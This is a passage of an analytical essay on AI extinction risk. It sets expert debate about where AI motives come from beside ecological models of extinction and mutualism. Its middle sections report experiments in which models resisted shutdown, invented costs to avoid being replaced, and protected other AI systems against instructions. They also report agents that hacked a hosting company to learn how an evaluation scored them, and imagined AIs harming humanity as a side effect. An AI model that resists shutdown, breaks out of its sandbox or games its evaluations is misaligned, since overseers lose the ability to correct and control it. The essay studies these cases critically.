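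Byrnes had not expected the danger to come from language models. He told the commenter that they would be moderately useful, much as computers and Zoom are. If they became far more powerful, he said, it would probably be because programmers had found a way to make them more like agents. Companies have since trained them to act as agents, so the exception he allowed for has mattered more than his prediction of moderate usefulness.

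### Motives from human writing

Language models don't fit Hawkins's scheme very well, because they learn from text written by people who have a brainstem, even though nobody has copied one into them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate what people write. In the second, reinforcement learning, trial and error makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The rewards may be for solving problems, completing tasks with software tools or giving answers that human raters approve of.

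The first stage may pass on motives as well as facts. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate with others, so a program that learns to predict their writing also learns how they pursue their goals. Suppose a model reads thousands of stories in which a character discovers a plot against his life. To predict the next lines, it must learn that such characters tend to plead, bargain or fight. If a user then gives it a scenario in which an AI system learns it will be replaced, the most likely continuation may be that the system objects. If the model controls software tools, its continuation can include actions as well as text.

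A language model can learn to behave as an evolved animal would because humans, who are evolved animals, wrote its training data. Nobody has to build in an instinct on purpose. LeCun and Zador did not consider this possibility in their 2019 argument, though their premise that AI systems never went through natural selection is still true of language models.

The same gap appears in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a sceptical Human Progress essay that begins with the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew after they decide to disconnect it. The essay holds that a properly designed AI has conditional goals that people control from outside. That may be true of a system whose designers choose each goal. But language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about HAL, and their designers don't choose each pattern the models pick up.

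In his interview, Richards said he was less afraid of an AI becoming a source of evil than of AI systems that would "always reflect our own evils to us". He offered this as a reason to worry about people more than machines. The contrast makes sense for a program that only writes text. It is less clear for an agent, because one of the evils it might reflect is a willingness to harm others to survive.

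In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Bengio said that pretraining will make an AI "inherit our self-preservation drives". Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, was surprised that Bengio put so much weight on imitation, since companies are working hard to turn models into agents with explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worries about both, and cited experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He said that protecting another system doesn't obviously help a model with its own task, but that protecting others like oneself is very human.

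This evidence is weaker than he suggests. In his September article, Bengio writes that cooperation follows rationally from seeking rewards whenever agents' goals overlap. An agent could therefore protect another for the same reason a business protects its supplier. The article also reverses the interview's emphasis, beginning with instrumental convergence and adding that imitation may reinforce the effect.

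The two explanations imply different behavior. A model that preserves itself only to finish a task should stop doing so once the task is done, or if its replacement would do the task equally well. A model that imitates human fear should respond more to how closely a situation resembles stories about survival, and might resist shutdown even with no task to finish. A third possibility is that the model was given conflicting instructions, to complete the work and to allow a shutdown, and followed the first.

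### What experiments on current models have found

In the best-known shutdown test, Schlatter and colleagues gave models software tools, a task and an environment with an explicit shutdown mechanism to see whether the models would allow a shutdown that left their work unfinished. Some models interfered with the mechanism, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which reviews such research. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports resistance rates as high as 97 per cent, even when the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere.

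That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe a typical model. It also doesn't reveal a motive, because a model might value the task more than the instruction about shutdown without valuing its own existence at all. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* similarly warns that when the small model in its experiment chooses the word "keep" over "stop", this doesn't show that the model has an objective of preserving itself. Still, the explicit instruction about shutdown makes it harder to blame the result on ambiguity, and people would have trouble controlling a machine that ignored such an instruction, whatever the reason.

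Lynch and colleagues (2025) put 16 major models into fictional crises to find out whether they would resist shutdown. Models behaved in self-preserving ways, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, identifies two problems. First, the scenarios offered only two options, and the harmful one was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the puzzle they were given. Second, some models explained their choices by their value to the organisation, which is different from wanting to survive for its own sake. Lynch and colleagues think the artificial setting may have led them to underestimate how common the behaviour is, but the two-option design could just as easily have led them to overestimate it.

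Migliarini and colleagues (2026) tested models for bias without relying on the models' own explanations. They asked models to decide whether one piece of software should replace another, and varied which of the two the model was. *Existential Indifference* describes a model as biased if it invents switching costs when it is the software in use but dismisses the same costs when it is the proposed replacement. An honest belief that upgrades are expensive would produce the same answer in both roles. However, the test can't distinguish a wish to survive from role-play, because human employees facing replacement also tend to say that replacing them would be costly, and a model may be imitating them.

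*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) tests the influence of text more directly by comparing the answers of 12 models to short and long versions of prompts. The longer prompts increased self-preservation language in ten of the models, most of all in Qwen3-32b, while prompts that constrained the answer reduced it in most of them. The paper attributes the increase to human talk about survival, which becomes a more likely continuation as the context grows, and concludes that the apparent self-preservation is "a simulation of ours". This supports the idea that models copy human motives, but the experiment measured what models wrote, not what they would do with tools. Calling the behaviour a simulation is also less reassuring once a model can act, because the model may use real software while simulating an attempt to avoid shutdown.

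*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests whether training text can create self-preserving behaviour. The researchers trained models on single exchanges in which an AI treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one, the AI is asked whether it is alive and answers that it isn't biologically, but that shutdown would lose unfinished work and the context it has built up. The researchers then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events, each lasting up to eight turns. A separate AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or action.

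The training carried over to these new situations, most strongly when the researchers had rewritten whole answers to include the reasons. In one conversation that scored 8, the model clearly argued for its own continuation but didn't refuse or deceive anyone. So training on text alone can lead a model to defend its existence, without evolution or any reward for surviving. But the researchers chose that text for this purpose, and ordinary human writing is far more varied and includes many people who accept death or step aside.

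Imitation probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), researchers added a sentence to scenarios in which models faced a threat to their survival. One sentence said that fulfilling the model's mission was the most important thing, another stressed the model's own value, and a third stressed its long-term interests. Each increased the rate of risky choices in every model tested. The effect of the mission sentence would be expected from instrumental convergence. The effect of stressing the model's value fits imitation better, although telling a model how valuable it is comes close to asking it to act like a character that values itself.

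In 2023, Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires and found that those with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This suggests that the second stage of training also contributes to a system's motives.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistent but weak. It considers two studies, the one by Lynch and colleagues and an earlier one by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024). Both put models in obvious emergencies. Neither tested for slower forms of self-preservation, such as gathering resources or hiding abilities over a long period, which matter more to the argument that AI could cause extinction. The experiments refute the claim that machines will never act to preserve themselves unless someone builds in a survival instinct, but they don't establish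 that any current model has a lasting desire to survive.

In an incident outside the laboratory in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their motive seems to have had little to do with survival. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how an evaluation was scoring them.

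In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". LeCun blames the designers of the leaky "sandboxes" that should have contained the agents, and considers such incidents entirely preventable. Bengio describes the incidents of that summer as agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified. The two descriptions are compatible if people specified the task and the agents chose the means. But LeCun's description makes his 2019 argument less reassuring, because it implies that agents with no survival instinct can do serious damage just by pursuing a task.

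### Should AI have goals?

In February 2026, LeCun and Bengio disagreed about what to do instead. Both attended the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, where LeCun gave a keynote. Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports his argument that an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and that language models can't.

LeCun then criticised Bengio in a post reprinted in the blog article *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). By LeCun's account, Bengio had told the summit that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives and desires. Bengio's model for such a system was an idealised human scientist. LeCun disagreed, writing, "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective."

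LeCun agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but he thought this was because they have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" whose text they learned from. Bengio has a similar worry about imitation. In 2019, LeCun had expected existential threats to come only from explicit design. By 2026 he accepted that a system could be unsafe because of what it had copied, though he still didn't believe that AI threatened humanity's survival.

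LeCun proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI. People would give the system its goals, including safety guardrails, and build it so that it could only pursue those goals within those limits. According to The Decoder, he also thinks that a machine able to predict whether an action will help or hinder its goal would have something that functions like emotion. LeCun would therefore deliberately give a machine part of what Hawkins hopes to leave out.

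Bengio set out his alternative in March with four colleagues at LawZero, where he is scientific director. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A program that learns to classify pictures as accurately as possible is not goal-directed, but it would acquire a preference if its makers artificially gave one class twice as much weight.

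They want to train a predictor with no such preferences. They would first label most of its training text as things that somebody said. If the internet filled up with claims that the earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them, whereas this predictor would learn more about the people who make them. They would then make sure that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Otherwise the system might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, just as a forecast that a bank will collapse can cause it to collapse.

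LeCun's objection seems to confuse two senses of "objective". Bengio's predictor has a training objective, which is to predict accurately, but it is supposed to have no preference about what happens. A weather program can likewise make useful forecasts without preferring sunshine. LeCun is right that a learning system needs an objective during training, but it doesn't follow that the system needs preferences about the world.

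LeCun has a better case on agents, which companies want because agents can take actions. Bengio accepts this. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have explained his idea better, and that LawZero's plan includes building an agent out of the predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal, then choose on that basis. So Bengio is also proposing a machine with goals and guardrails. The remaining difference is that his agent would rely on a predictor with no goals of its own, while LeCun would build the goals and limits into the acting system from the start.

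LeCun's design would remove motives that a system might copy from human text, if it worked as he intends. But a machine that can only pursue its goal resembles the coffee robot, and its safety would depend on guardrails that cover every harmful shortcut. Byrnes's question about which objectives to install would also remain unanswered. Bengio's design tries to deal with both copied and instrumental motives, but Fornasiere and colleagues don't yet know how to make sure that the predictor accurately judges what would happen if it gave a different answer.

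Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody can guarantee that the methods companies use now will fail, but that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly is unacceptable to him.

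## Does greater intelligence cause extinctions?

A machine with dangerous goals would also need the power to act on them. Some people assume it would have that power because they think more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. In an article about Bengio's warnings, Global News traces the fear of rogue AI to humans "losing our competitive edge at the top of the food chain".

Richards and colleagues directed the ecological part of their Noema essay against this argument. They say that species don't form a ranking with the cleverest at the top, but depend on one another in a web that has no top or bottom. Biologists do talk about dominance, but according to the essay they usually mean a relationship between individuals of the same species, as when one hen regularly drives another away from food. (Ecologists also call a species dominant if it makes up most of the living matter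 in a place, as beech does in a beech wood. That sense has nothing to do with intelligence either.)

Their main counterexample is the Late Devonian period, about 370 million years ago, when land plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. This may have helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species. Many of the victims were animals, and presumably more intelligent than plants. On one common account, deeper roots broke up rock and released nutrients that washed into the sea. Algae flourished, and when they died, their decay used up the oxygen in the water. Geologists still disagree about how much of the extinction plants explain, and volcanic eruptions are a rival explanation. But even if plants played only a small part, nobody would explain the extinction by comparing the intelligence of the victims with that of the survivors.

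Richards and colleagues then list three ways in which one species can drive another extinct. It can compete for the same resources, hunt or over-consume the other species, or change the climate or habitat until the other can't live there. They say none of these applies to AI "as it stands". People supply AI's energy, chips and raw materials, so it isn't competing with them for resources. It can't physically hunt anyone, although it could kill large numbers of people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. And the people who build data centres and power stations still control its effect on the climate.

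### What the gorilla problem claims

Russell makes a more careful argument from the relations between species in his book *Human Compatible*, in a passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage leading to humans. Gorillas now have, he writes, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell's gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once they share the world with much more intelligent machines.

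Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, makes the same argument without the gorilla comparison. He says that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that people are going to build machines with superhuman intelligence, so they'll have to find a way to keep power forever over something more powerful than they are. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do.

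More intelligent species don't always exterminate others. Gorillas still exist, but Russell's point is that their survival depends on what humans decide. An essay in Nautilus applies the same idea to chimpanzees and blackbirds, and grants that no longer being the most intelligent beings on Earth might not be very worrying by itself, since people might find ways to stay in control.

Russell also agrees with Richards and colleagues that intelligence isn't a single scale. He points out that a search engine has excellent memory but can't plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore doesn't expect AI to overtake human intelligence at a single moment. His argument requires machines to become better than people at whatever gives people control, which could happen without machines surpassing people in every respect. So the essay's criticism of a ladder of species succeeds against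 the "top of the food chain" argument but mostly doesn't apply to Russell's.

His premise about other species is still too broad. Humans have a great deal of power over gorillas, but much less over rats, mosquitoes and viruses. People have tried to get rid of rats for centuries without success. Gorillas do badly because they are large, breed slowly and live in forests that people want to use. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio argues that an AI wouldn't have to surpass people at everything to be dangerous, because a virus, the least intelligent entity of all, could destroy humanity. That agrees with the example of the Devonian plants. It also makes AI more worrying, since a machine might do enormous damage without being a superintelligence.

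Humans have traits from both sides of this comparison. They breed slowly, as gorillas do, but there are more than eight billion of them, they live on every continent, and they can work out what is happening to them and organise against it. They can also influence what AI systems are like, whereas gorillas had no say in what humans would want. Russell's proposal to build machines like the uncertain robot in the off-switch game depends on this difference. According to the NZ Herald, solving what Russell calls the King Midas problem (getting exactly what you asked for, with disastrous results) would also solve the gorilla problem, because machines and people would no longer be in conflict.

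The comparison with gorillas shows that one species can come to depend on the choices of another that doesn't hate it. To make the case for extinction, a risk proponent also has to argue that the machines' objectives will differ from ours, which is the second step of the four-step argument.

### Competition without intelligence or hostility

Ecologists have a precise account of how one species can eliminate another just by using what it needs. They call the result competitive exclusion, and the standard model of it dates from the 1920s and 1930s, when Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote down these equations for two competing species:

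dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ · (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ · (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁)/K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, and the left-hand side is how fast each number is changing. r is how fast a species grows when it has plenty of room. K is its carrying capacity, the number the habitat can support without the other species. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one member of species 2 reduces the room for species 1. If it is 1.2, each extra member of species 2 takes up as much of species 1's room as 1.2 extra members of species 1 would.

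Suppose both carrying capacities are 100. Each member of species 2 limits species 1's growth as much as 1.2 members of species 1 would, while each member of species 1 limits species 2's growth only as much as 0.6 members of species 2 would. Species 1 has reached its carrying capacity when ten members of species 2 arrive. A species grows when the bracketed term in its equation is positive and shrinks when that term is negative.

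| Species 1 | Species 2 | Bracket for species 1 | Bracket for species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 − 100 − 12 = −12 | 100 − 10 − 60 = 30 |
| 50 | 60 | 100 − 50 − 72 = −22 | 100 − 60 − 30 = 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 100 − 10 − 108 = −18 | 100 − 90 − 6 = 4 |

Species 1 declines until it dies out, leaving 100 of species 2. Species 1 couldn't recover even if a few members returned, because those 100 would limit its growth as much as 120 of its own members would, which is more than the habitat can hold.

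If both coefficients were 0.6, neither species would die out, and the numbers would settle at 62.5 each. In general, when the carrying capacities are equal, the two species coexist if both coefficients are below 1. That means each species gets in its own way more than it gets in the other's, usually because they use somewhat different resources. (If both coefficients are above 1, the species that starts with a large enough lead wins.)

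The equations have no term for intelligence or hostility. Species 2 doesn't attack species 1 or even notice it. This supports Richards and colleagues' claim that intelligence doesn't decide such contests, but it doesn't support the idea that a species without aggressive instincts is harmless to its neighbours.

Intelligence can still affect the numbers that go into the equations. People who drain a marsh to plant wheat lower the carrying capacity for everything that lived there. If someone destroys half the habitat that species 1 uses in the earlier example, where two species coexisted with coefficients of 0.6, its carrying capacity falls to 50. A hundred members of species 2 have the same competitive effect on species 1 as 60 of its own members, which is more than its habitat can now support, so species 1 dies out even though species 2 hasn't changed.

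### What has caused extinctions

*Biotic Globalization* (Davis, 2003), a review of what happens when species arrive in new places, found that introduced predators and diseases had caused many well-documented extinctions, especially on islands and in lakes, but introduced competitors had caused very few. Davis offers two possible explanations. Extinction by competition may take longer, so some losses may be still to come, or newcomers may be much more dangerous to species they eat or infect than to species they compete with. He concludes that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction.

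Sax and Gaines, in *Species Invasions and Extinction*, found that oceanic islands now have almost exactly as many naturalised plant species as native ones, so the number of plant species on them has roughly doubled. If competition usually led to exclusion, many native plants would have disappeared, but few have. Introduced predators, by contrast, have wiped out many of the islands' native animals.

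Blackburn (2019) compared alien species, which people have moved outside their natural range, with native ones. Alien species were associated with 261 animal extinctions and 39 plant extinctions since 1500, and native species with 21 and 7. More than one cause can contribute to the same extinction, and the causes also interact. Chase, Abrams and colleagues note in *The interaction between predation and competition* that different researchers have claimed that predation strengthens competition, weakens it or hardly affects it.

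The killers in these cases were often no cleverer than their victims. Inverse's *Invasive "Alien" Species Are the Primary Cause of Recent Global Extinctions* describes the brown tree snake, which reached Guam by accident on a military cargo ship after the Second World War and eliminated several species of birds, bats and lizards from the island. In another of its examples, purple sea urchins, no longer held in check by sea otters, destroyed the kelp that Steller's sea cows ate. A sea urchin has no brain, and a sea cow was a mammal several metres long. (People also hunted the sea cows, so the urchins don't deserve all the blame.)

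Richards and colleagues go too far the other way when they write that they know of no non-human animal that has exterminated a less intelligent one. Rats have eaten island snails and insects to extinction, although they generally reached the islands on human ships.

The largest body of evidence on how a highly intelligent species affects others comes from humans, and it is mixed. After people reached Australia, the Americas and many islands, most of the large animals there died out. In Australia, almost nothing heavier than 90 kilograms survived except the saltwater crocodile. A much larger share of large animals survived in Africa and Eurasia, which *Intergenerational justice, the impending sixth mass extinction, reproduction and advanced biotechnologies* attributes to their long evolution alongside humans. According to the same review, hunting and migration don't fully explain the losses.

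Birds show a similar pattern. *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* estimates that extinctions peaked around 1300, at roughly 80 times the normal rate, after people first settled Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. The settlers brought pigs, dogs, chickens and Polynesian rats.

The people who reached New Zealand were no more intelligent than the people who stayed in Africa, so intelligence can't explain why the results were so different. The prey's experience of humans probably explains more. Someone worried about AI risk might reply that people have no experience of superintelligent machines, just as New Zealand's birds had none of humans. That is a reasonable warning against relying on humanity's record of survival. But people can learn about a new danger within a few years, while the birds needed many generations to evolve a fear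 of hunters.

Bengio writes in his FAQ that smarter species can inadvertently cause the extinction of less smart ones, citing other hominids and more than 900 species lost in the past 500 years. His figure is sound. *Evolving conservation* gives the International Union for Conservation of Nature's estimate of about 927 species lost between the start of the 16th century and 2025, and the University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* reports an analysis of 912. His hominid example is less certain, because scientists still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared.

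The evidence also supports the word "inadvertently". People did not bring the snake to Guam to get rid of its birds. But Bengio's "smarter" covers a long chain of causes, in which people used their intelligence to build the ship that carried the snake, and the snake then ate the birds. University of Arizona researchers found that invasive species on islands caused most of these past extinctions, while the main threat now is habitat destruction. In both cases people do the damage mainly through what they build, move and clear. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* likewise attributes the current wave of extinctions to advanced technology, whose effects include greenhouse gas emissions, warming and severe erosion. By this account, the most intelligent species on the planet is doing harm in the same general way as the Devonian plants did.

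Many of the extinct species lived on islands, which gives sceptics some support. A single species of snake or a forest fire can wipe out a species with a small range, whereas humans live almost everywhere. But a large population doesn't guarantee survival. The passenger pigeon once numbered in the billions, and the last one died in 1914.

### Harm as a side effect

Bengio and Russell mainly fear the third route on the Noema list. In his FAQ, Bengio uses Russell's example of gorillas to explain how harm could come from a goal that has nothing to do with people. Humans are driving gorillas towards extinction without intending to, because they put other goals, such as profit, first. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio imagines an AI that decides more computing power would help it achieve its goal, so it turns most of the planet into computing infrastructure and destroys humanity as a side effect.

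Russell's example, in the Herald's account, is an AI that people ask to reduce the acidity of the oceans. It finds a method that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates. The biology is wrong, because with a quarter of the oxygen gone, a person at sea level would still get about as much as the millions of people in Bogotá and Mexico City get today. But the mistake doesn't affect Russell's argument. A method that used up three-quarters of the oxygen would kill nearly everyone, and the AI's goal would still not include keeping people alive.

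Richards and colleagues include changes to habitat among their three routes to extinction, but they discuss only the carbon emissions of AI in 2023, when people decided how much of it to run. Bengio and Russell are describing a future machine that makes large changes to the environment on its own initiative. The essay's conclusion is limited to AI "as it stands", so it is true of the AI of 2023 but leaves open what would happen if machines gained control over mines, factories and power stations. Richards and colleagues reply that a fully automated economy is a long way off and that people could intervene at each major step towards it.

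The Devonian example supports Russell's argument at least as well as it supports the essay's. The plants weren't competing with fish and had no aims concerning them, but may have helped to kill them by changing the sea. An ecologist who accepts that account has no biological reason to deny that a machine could do the same.

However, the story only supports the claim that this could happen. We can't use ecology to estimate the probability that an AI would want to remake the environment or be able to, but ecology does provide evidence about what usually happens to the victims. When people clear a forest, most of the species in it become rarer and survive in what is left. Harm done as a side effect tends to leave survivors because nobody is trying to kill them all. This supports the sceptics on extinction in the strict sense, but it matters less for existential risk as a whole, which doesn't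 require extinction. A few thousand people living on land that machines didn't need would be in much the same position as the gorillas.

Besides side effects, risk proponents describe deliberate killing and competition with people. Bengio imagines an AI that, when asked to fix the climate, designs a virus to kill people because they are the main obstacle. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire physical and computational resources, which could bring it into competition with people. In October 2025, Fortune quoted Bengio as saying that building very intelligent machines with goals of self-preservation is "like creating a competitor to humanity". Richards and colleagues object to this kind of language. Bengio's reasoning doesn't depend on it, since a machine whose goals required the land under a city could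 destroy the city whether or not an ecologist would call the machine a competitor.

### Are people and AI already competing for electricity?

The essay argues that because people provide AI's resources, AI isn't competing with people for them. But that doesn't follow. Farmers provide cattle with everything they need, and wild animals have still lost vast areas of forest and grassland to pasture and feed crops. The cattle didn't need to outwit the wild animals, because they had human support and the land could serve only one purpose at a time.

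Electricity is similar on a grid with little spare capacity, because a megawatt that goes to a data centre can't also heat homes. In 2023, Bengio estimated that a human brain needs about 12 watts and a cluster of 10,000 AI chips about a million. On those figures, one cluster uses as much power as some 80,000 brains. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity the year before, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that consumption. The share is much higher in some places, such as Ireland, where data centres used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office.

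In the Lotka-Volterra equations, the competition coefficient is no longer zero, but worldwide it is small and far below the level at which AI could displace people. Richards and colleagues expected demand to stay modest partly because they thought a company need train a large general-purpose model only once and could then adapt it to many uses, but companies have kept training new and larger ones.

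The essay is right that electricity companies, planning authorities and governments decide how much power a data centre gets. They can also refuse a connection. For now, the competition is between people who want electricity for AI and people who want it for something else.

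## Would AI systems and people go on needing each other?

People run the power stations, so they can refuse to supply a data centre with electricity. Richards and colleagues think this kind of dependence would protect humanity even from a superintelligence, because it would presumably know that it couldn't maintain itself without people and so would try to keep them alive. They base their prediction of mutualism on this need for people, which they compare to people's need for the plants that produce oxygen.

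The protection would end with full automation, when a superintelligence might decide it no longer needed people and kill them. Richards and colleagues call each major step towards that point a "natural checkpoint" for human intervention.

This argument is hard to combine with LeCun and Zador's. If an AI system has no wish to survive, needing people to keep it running gives it no reason to spare them. A sceptic can answer that any system with a goal must keep running to achieve it, but that is the instrumental convergence thesis, which LeCun resisted. Even then, the system would need people to run the power stations only until it achieved its goal, which could take as little as a week.

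The comparison with plants is only partly reassuring. People need oxygen, but they have still cleared a large part of the world's forests, because they don't need any particular forest. Much of the oxygen also comes from microbes in the sea. A machine that needed human workers might similarly need only a few million of the more than eight billion people alive.

Understanding a dependence also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas himself writes that people are clever enough to know they are upsetting the climate they live in, but not yet collectively intelligent enough to take the obvious steps to stop. A superintelligence might do better, but that is a guess about its character as well as its intelligence.

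### AI as the latest merger

Agüera y Arcas makes a fuller case for mutualism in the book. He starts from a 1995 article in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution. In a major transition, small things that used to reproduce separately form a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. The parts specialise, and the whole has new ways to store and pass on information. For example, at least 1.5 billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another cell. Its descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal cells. Biologists call this kind of merger symbiogenesis.

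Agüera y Arcas thinks the pattern continued into human history. Farming joined people to crops and livestock. Steam power then joined them to coal-burning machines, and the extra energy allowed the human population to grow enormously. He expects AI, which joins human brains to electronic predictors, to be another major transition.

On this view, it makes little sense to ask which partner is in charge. It is hard to say, for example, whether farmers control wheat or wheat controls farmers. In "Pecking Order", he describes dominance as a trick that lets quarrelsome animals of one species avoid constant fights. AI agents, he writes, "are not fellow apes vying for status", and they depend on people, wheat and cows even more than humans do. Unlike wheat, he concedes, AI can model human behaviour, including jealousy and possessiveness. In "X-Risk", he ranks the danger of unfriendly superintelligence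 above that of an asteroid strike but far below that of nuclear war or climate change.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the same idea to AI agents. They expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions of agents in groups that keep changing, with no single giant mind, and they say humans will "remain in the loop". They also want institutions in which AI systems check one another, so that a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for bias. This is partly a forecast and partly a proposal. If the partnership depends on people building the right institutions, the history of evolution can't guarantee that it will go well.

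The history offers some reassurance about extinction. Agüera y Arcas points out that bacteria still live alongside cells that contain mitochondria, and solitary insects alongside colonies. But some of the organisms that merged lost nearly all their independence. The ancestor of mitochondria probably had thousands of genes, while human mitochondria have 37 and can't survive long outside a cell. Agüera y Arcas also mentions battery chickens, which are extremely numerous, though nobody would call them winners. People could survive a merger with AI on similar terms and still lose most of what they might have become, which would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

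A further difficulty with the comparison is that AI and people can reproduce independently. A mitochondrion reaches the next generation inside an animal's egg, so if the animal dies without offspring, its mitochondria leave no descendants either. This gives the two partners a strong common interest. But a company can copy a model onto thousands of computers whether or not anyone has children, and people don't need computers to have them. By Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's first criterion, AI and people are much closer to trading partners than to a cell and its mitochondria.

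### What keeps partners together

When organisms trade benefits, each can gain in the short run by giving less. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* calls conflict and breakdown "ever likely" for this reason. It also notes that mutualisms are abundant in a wide range of habitats, so something must keep many of them from breaking down.

Clover and peas, for example, get nitrogen from bacteria called rhizobia, which live in small lumps, or nodules, on their roots. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon. Making usable nitrogen takes energy, so a bacterium that took the carbon without supplying nitrogen could put more energy into its own reproduction.

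A plant could avoid such cheats by choosing good partners at the start, which biologists call partner choice. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* tested this by creating bacteria that couldn't supply nitrogen but were otherwise genetically identical to ones that could. Pea plants couldn't distinguish the two before nodules formed, and grew nodules for both.

Plants can also impose sanctions afterwards. According to *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*, peas and their relatives can cut off oxygen to nodules that produce no nitrogen. Fig trees, which rely on wasps for pollination, drop fruits in which the wasps have laid too many eggs. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* explains that plants in particular need this control because cheats are much more likely to appear among their bacteria, which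 reproduce in hours, than among the plants, which take months or years.

In a partnership with AI, people are the slow partner. They can impose something like the plant's sanctions, by retraining a model that misbehaves or switching it off. However, a clover plant in poor soil can do without one bad nodule only if it has others to rely on. Agüera y Arcas gives an example of how this kind of dependence grows. A nuclear explosion in space could destroy most of the electronics in the United States. In 1924 that would not have been a catastrophe, because only half of American homes had electricity and most essential machinery was mechanical. Now it would stop water pumps, farms and transport, and people would soon die in huge numbers. If hospitals and farms come to rely on AI in the same way, people will find it harder to carry out a threat to switch it off.

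Sanctions can also weaken because they work. When cheats are rare, a plant gains little from detecting them, so plants that put fewer resources into detection do better until the cheats return. *From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025) models this kind of interaction, in which one partner's ability to discriminate evolves together with the service the other provides. It treats mutualism and antagonism as ends of a range along which a relationship can move.

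*A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* simulates trade between plants and fungi under many different conditions. In 8 per cent of the simulated landscapes, the average relationship settled into a lasting pattern of switching between mutualism and parasitism. In many other runs, a period of parasitism was followed by stable mutualism, and in some by extinction. A simulation can't show what AI will do, but this one shows that a relationship can benefit both sides on average while some members of one side lose from it.

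### How partnerships end

*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) describes three ways a mutualism can break down: a partner becomes harmful, switches to a new partner, or abandons the relationship. The best evidence on abandonment comes from the fungi that live in plant roots and trade minerals for carbon. Most land plants still have these fungi, more than 400 million years after the partnership began.

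Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, looked for seed plants that had lost the fungal partnership and found about 25 independent cases. The loss was stable only where the plants had gained other root partners or evolved another way to get nutrients. *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* dates the loss to between 88 and 97 million years ago in the cabbage family, and to around 90 million years ago in the common ancestor of rushes and sedges.

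Carnivorous plants are an imperfect example, although they can get minerals from insects. Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025), in *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, found that several groups had separately lost the fungal partnership. Some had lost it before they became carnivorous, so insects can't have been the original replacement in every case. One carnivorous species, *Roridula gorgonias*, still forms the partnership.

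Only twenty-five breakdowns among all the world's seed plants gives sceptics considerable support, because it suggests that need can hold partners together for an extremely long time. But Werner and colleagues also identified a condition for abandonment close to the one in the Noema essay: a partnership is in danger when one side finds another source of what it was getting. Plants found new sources by chance over millions of years, whereas engineers are trying to build machines that can replace human workers.

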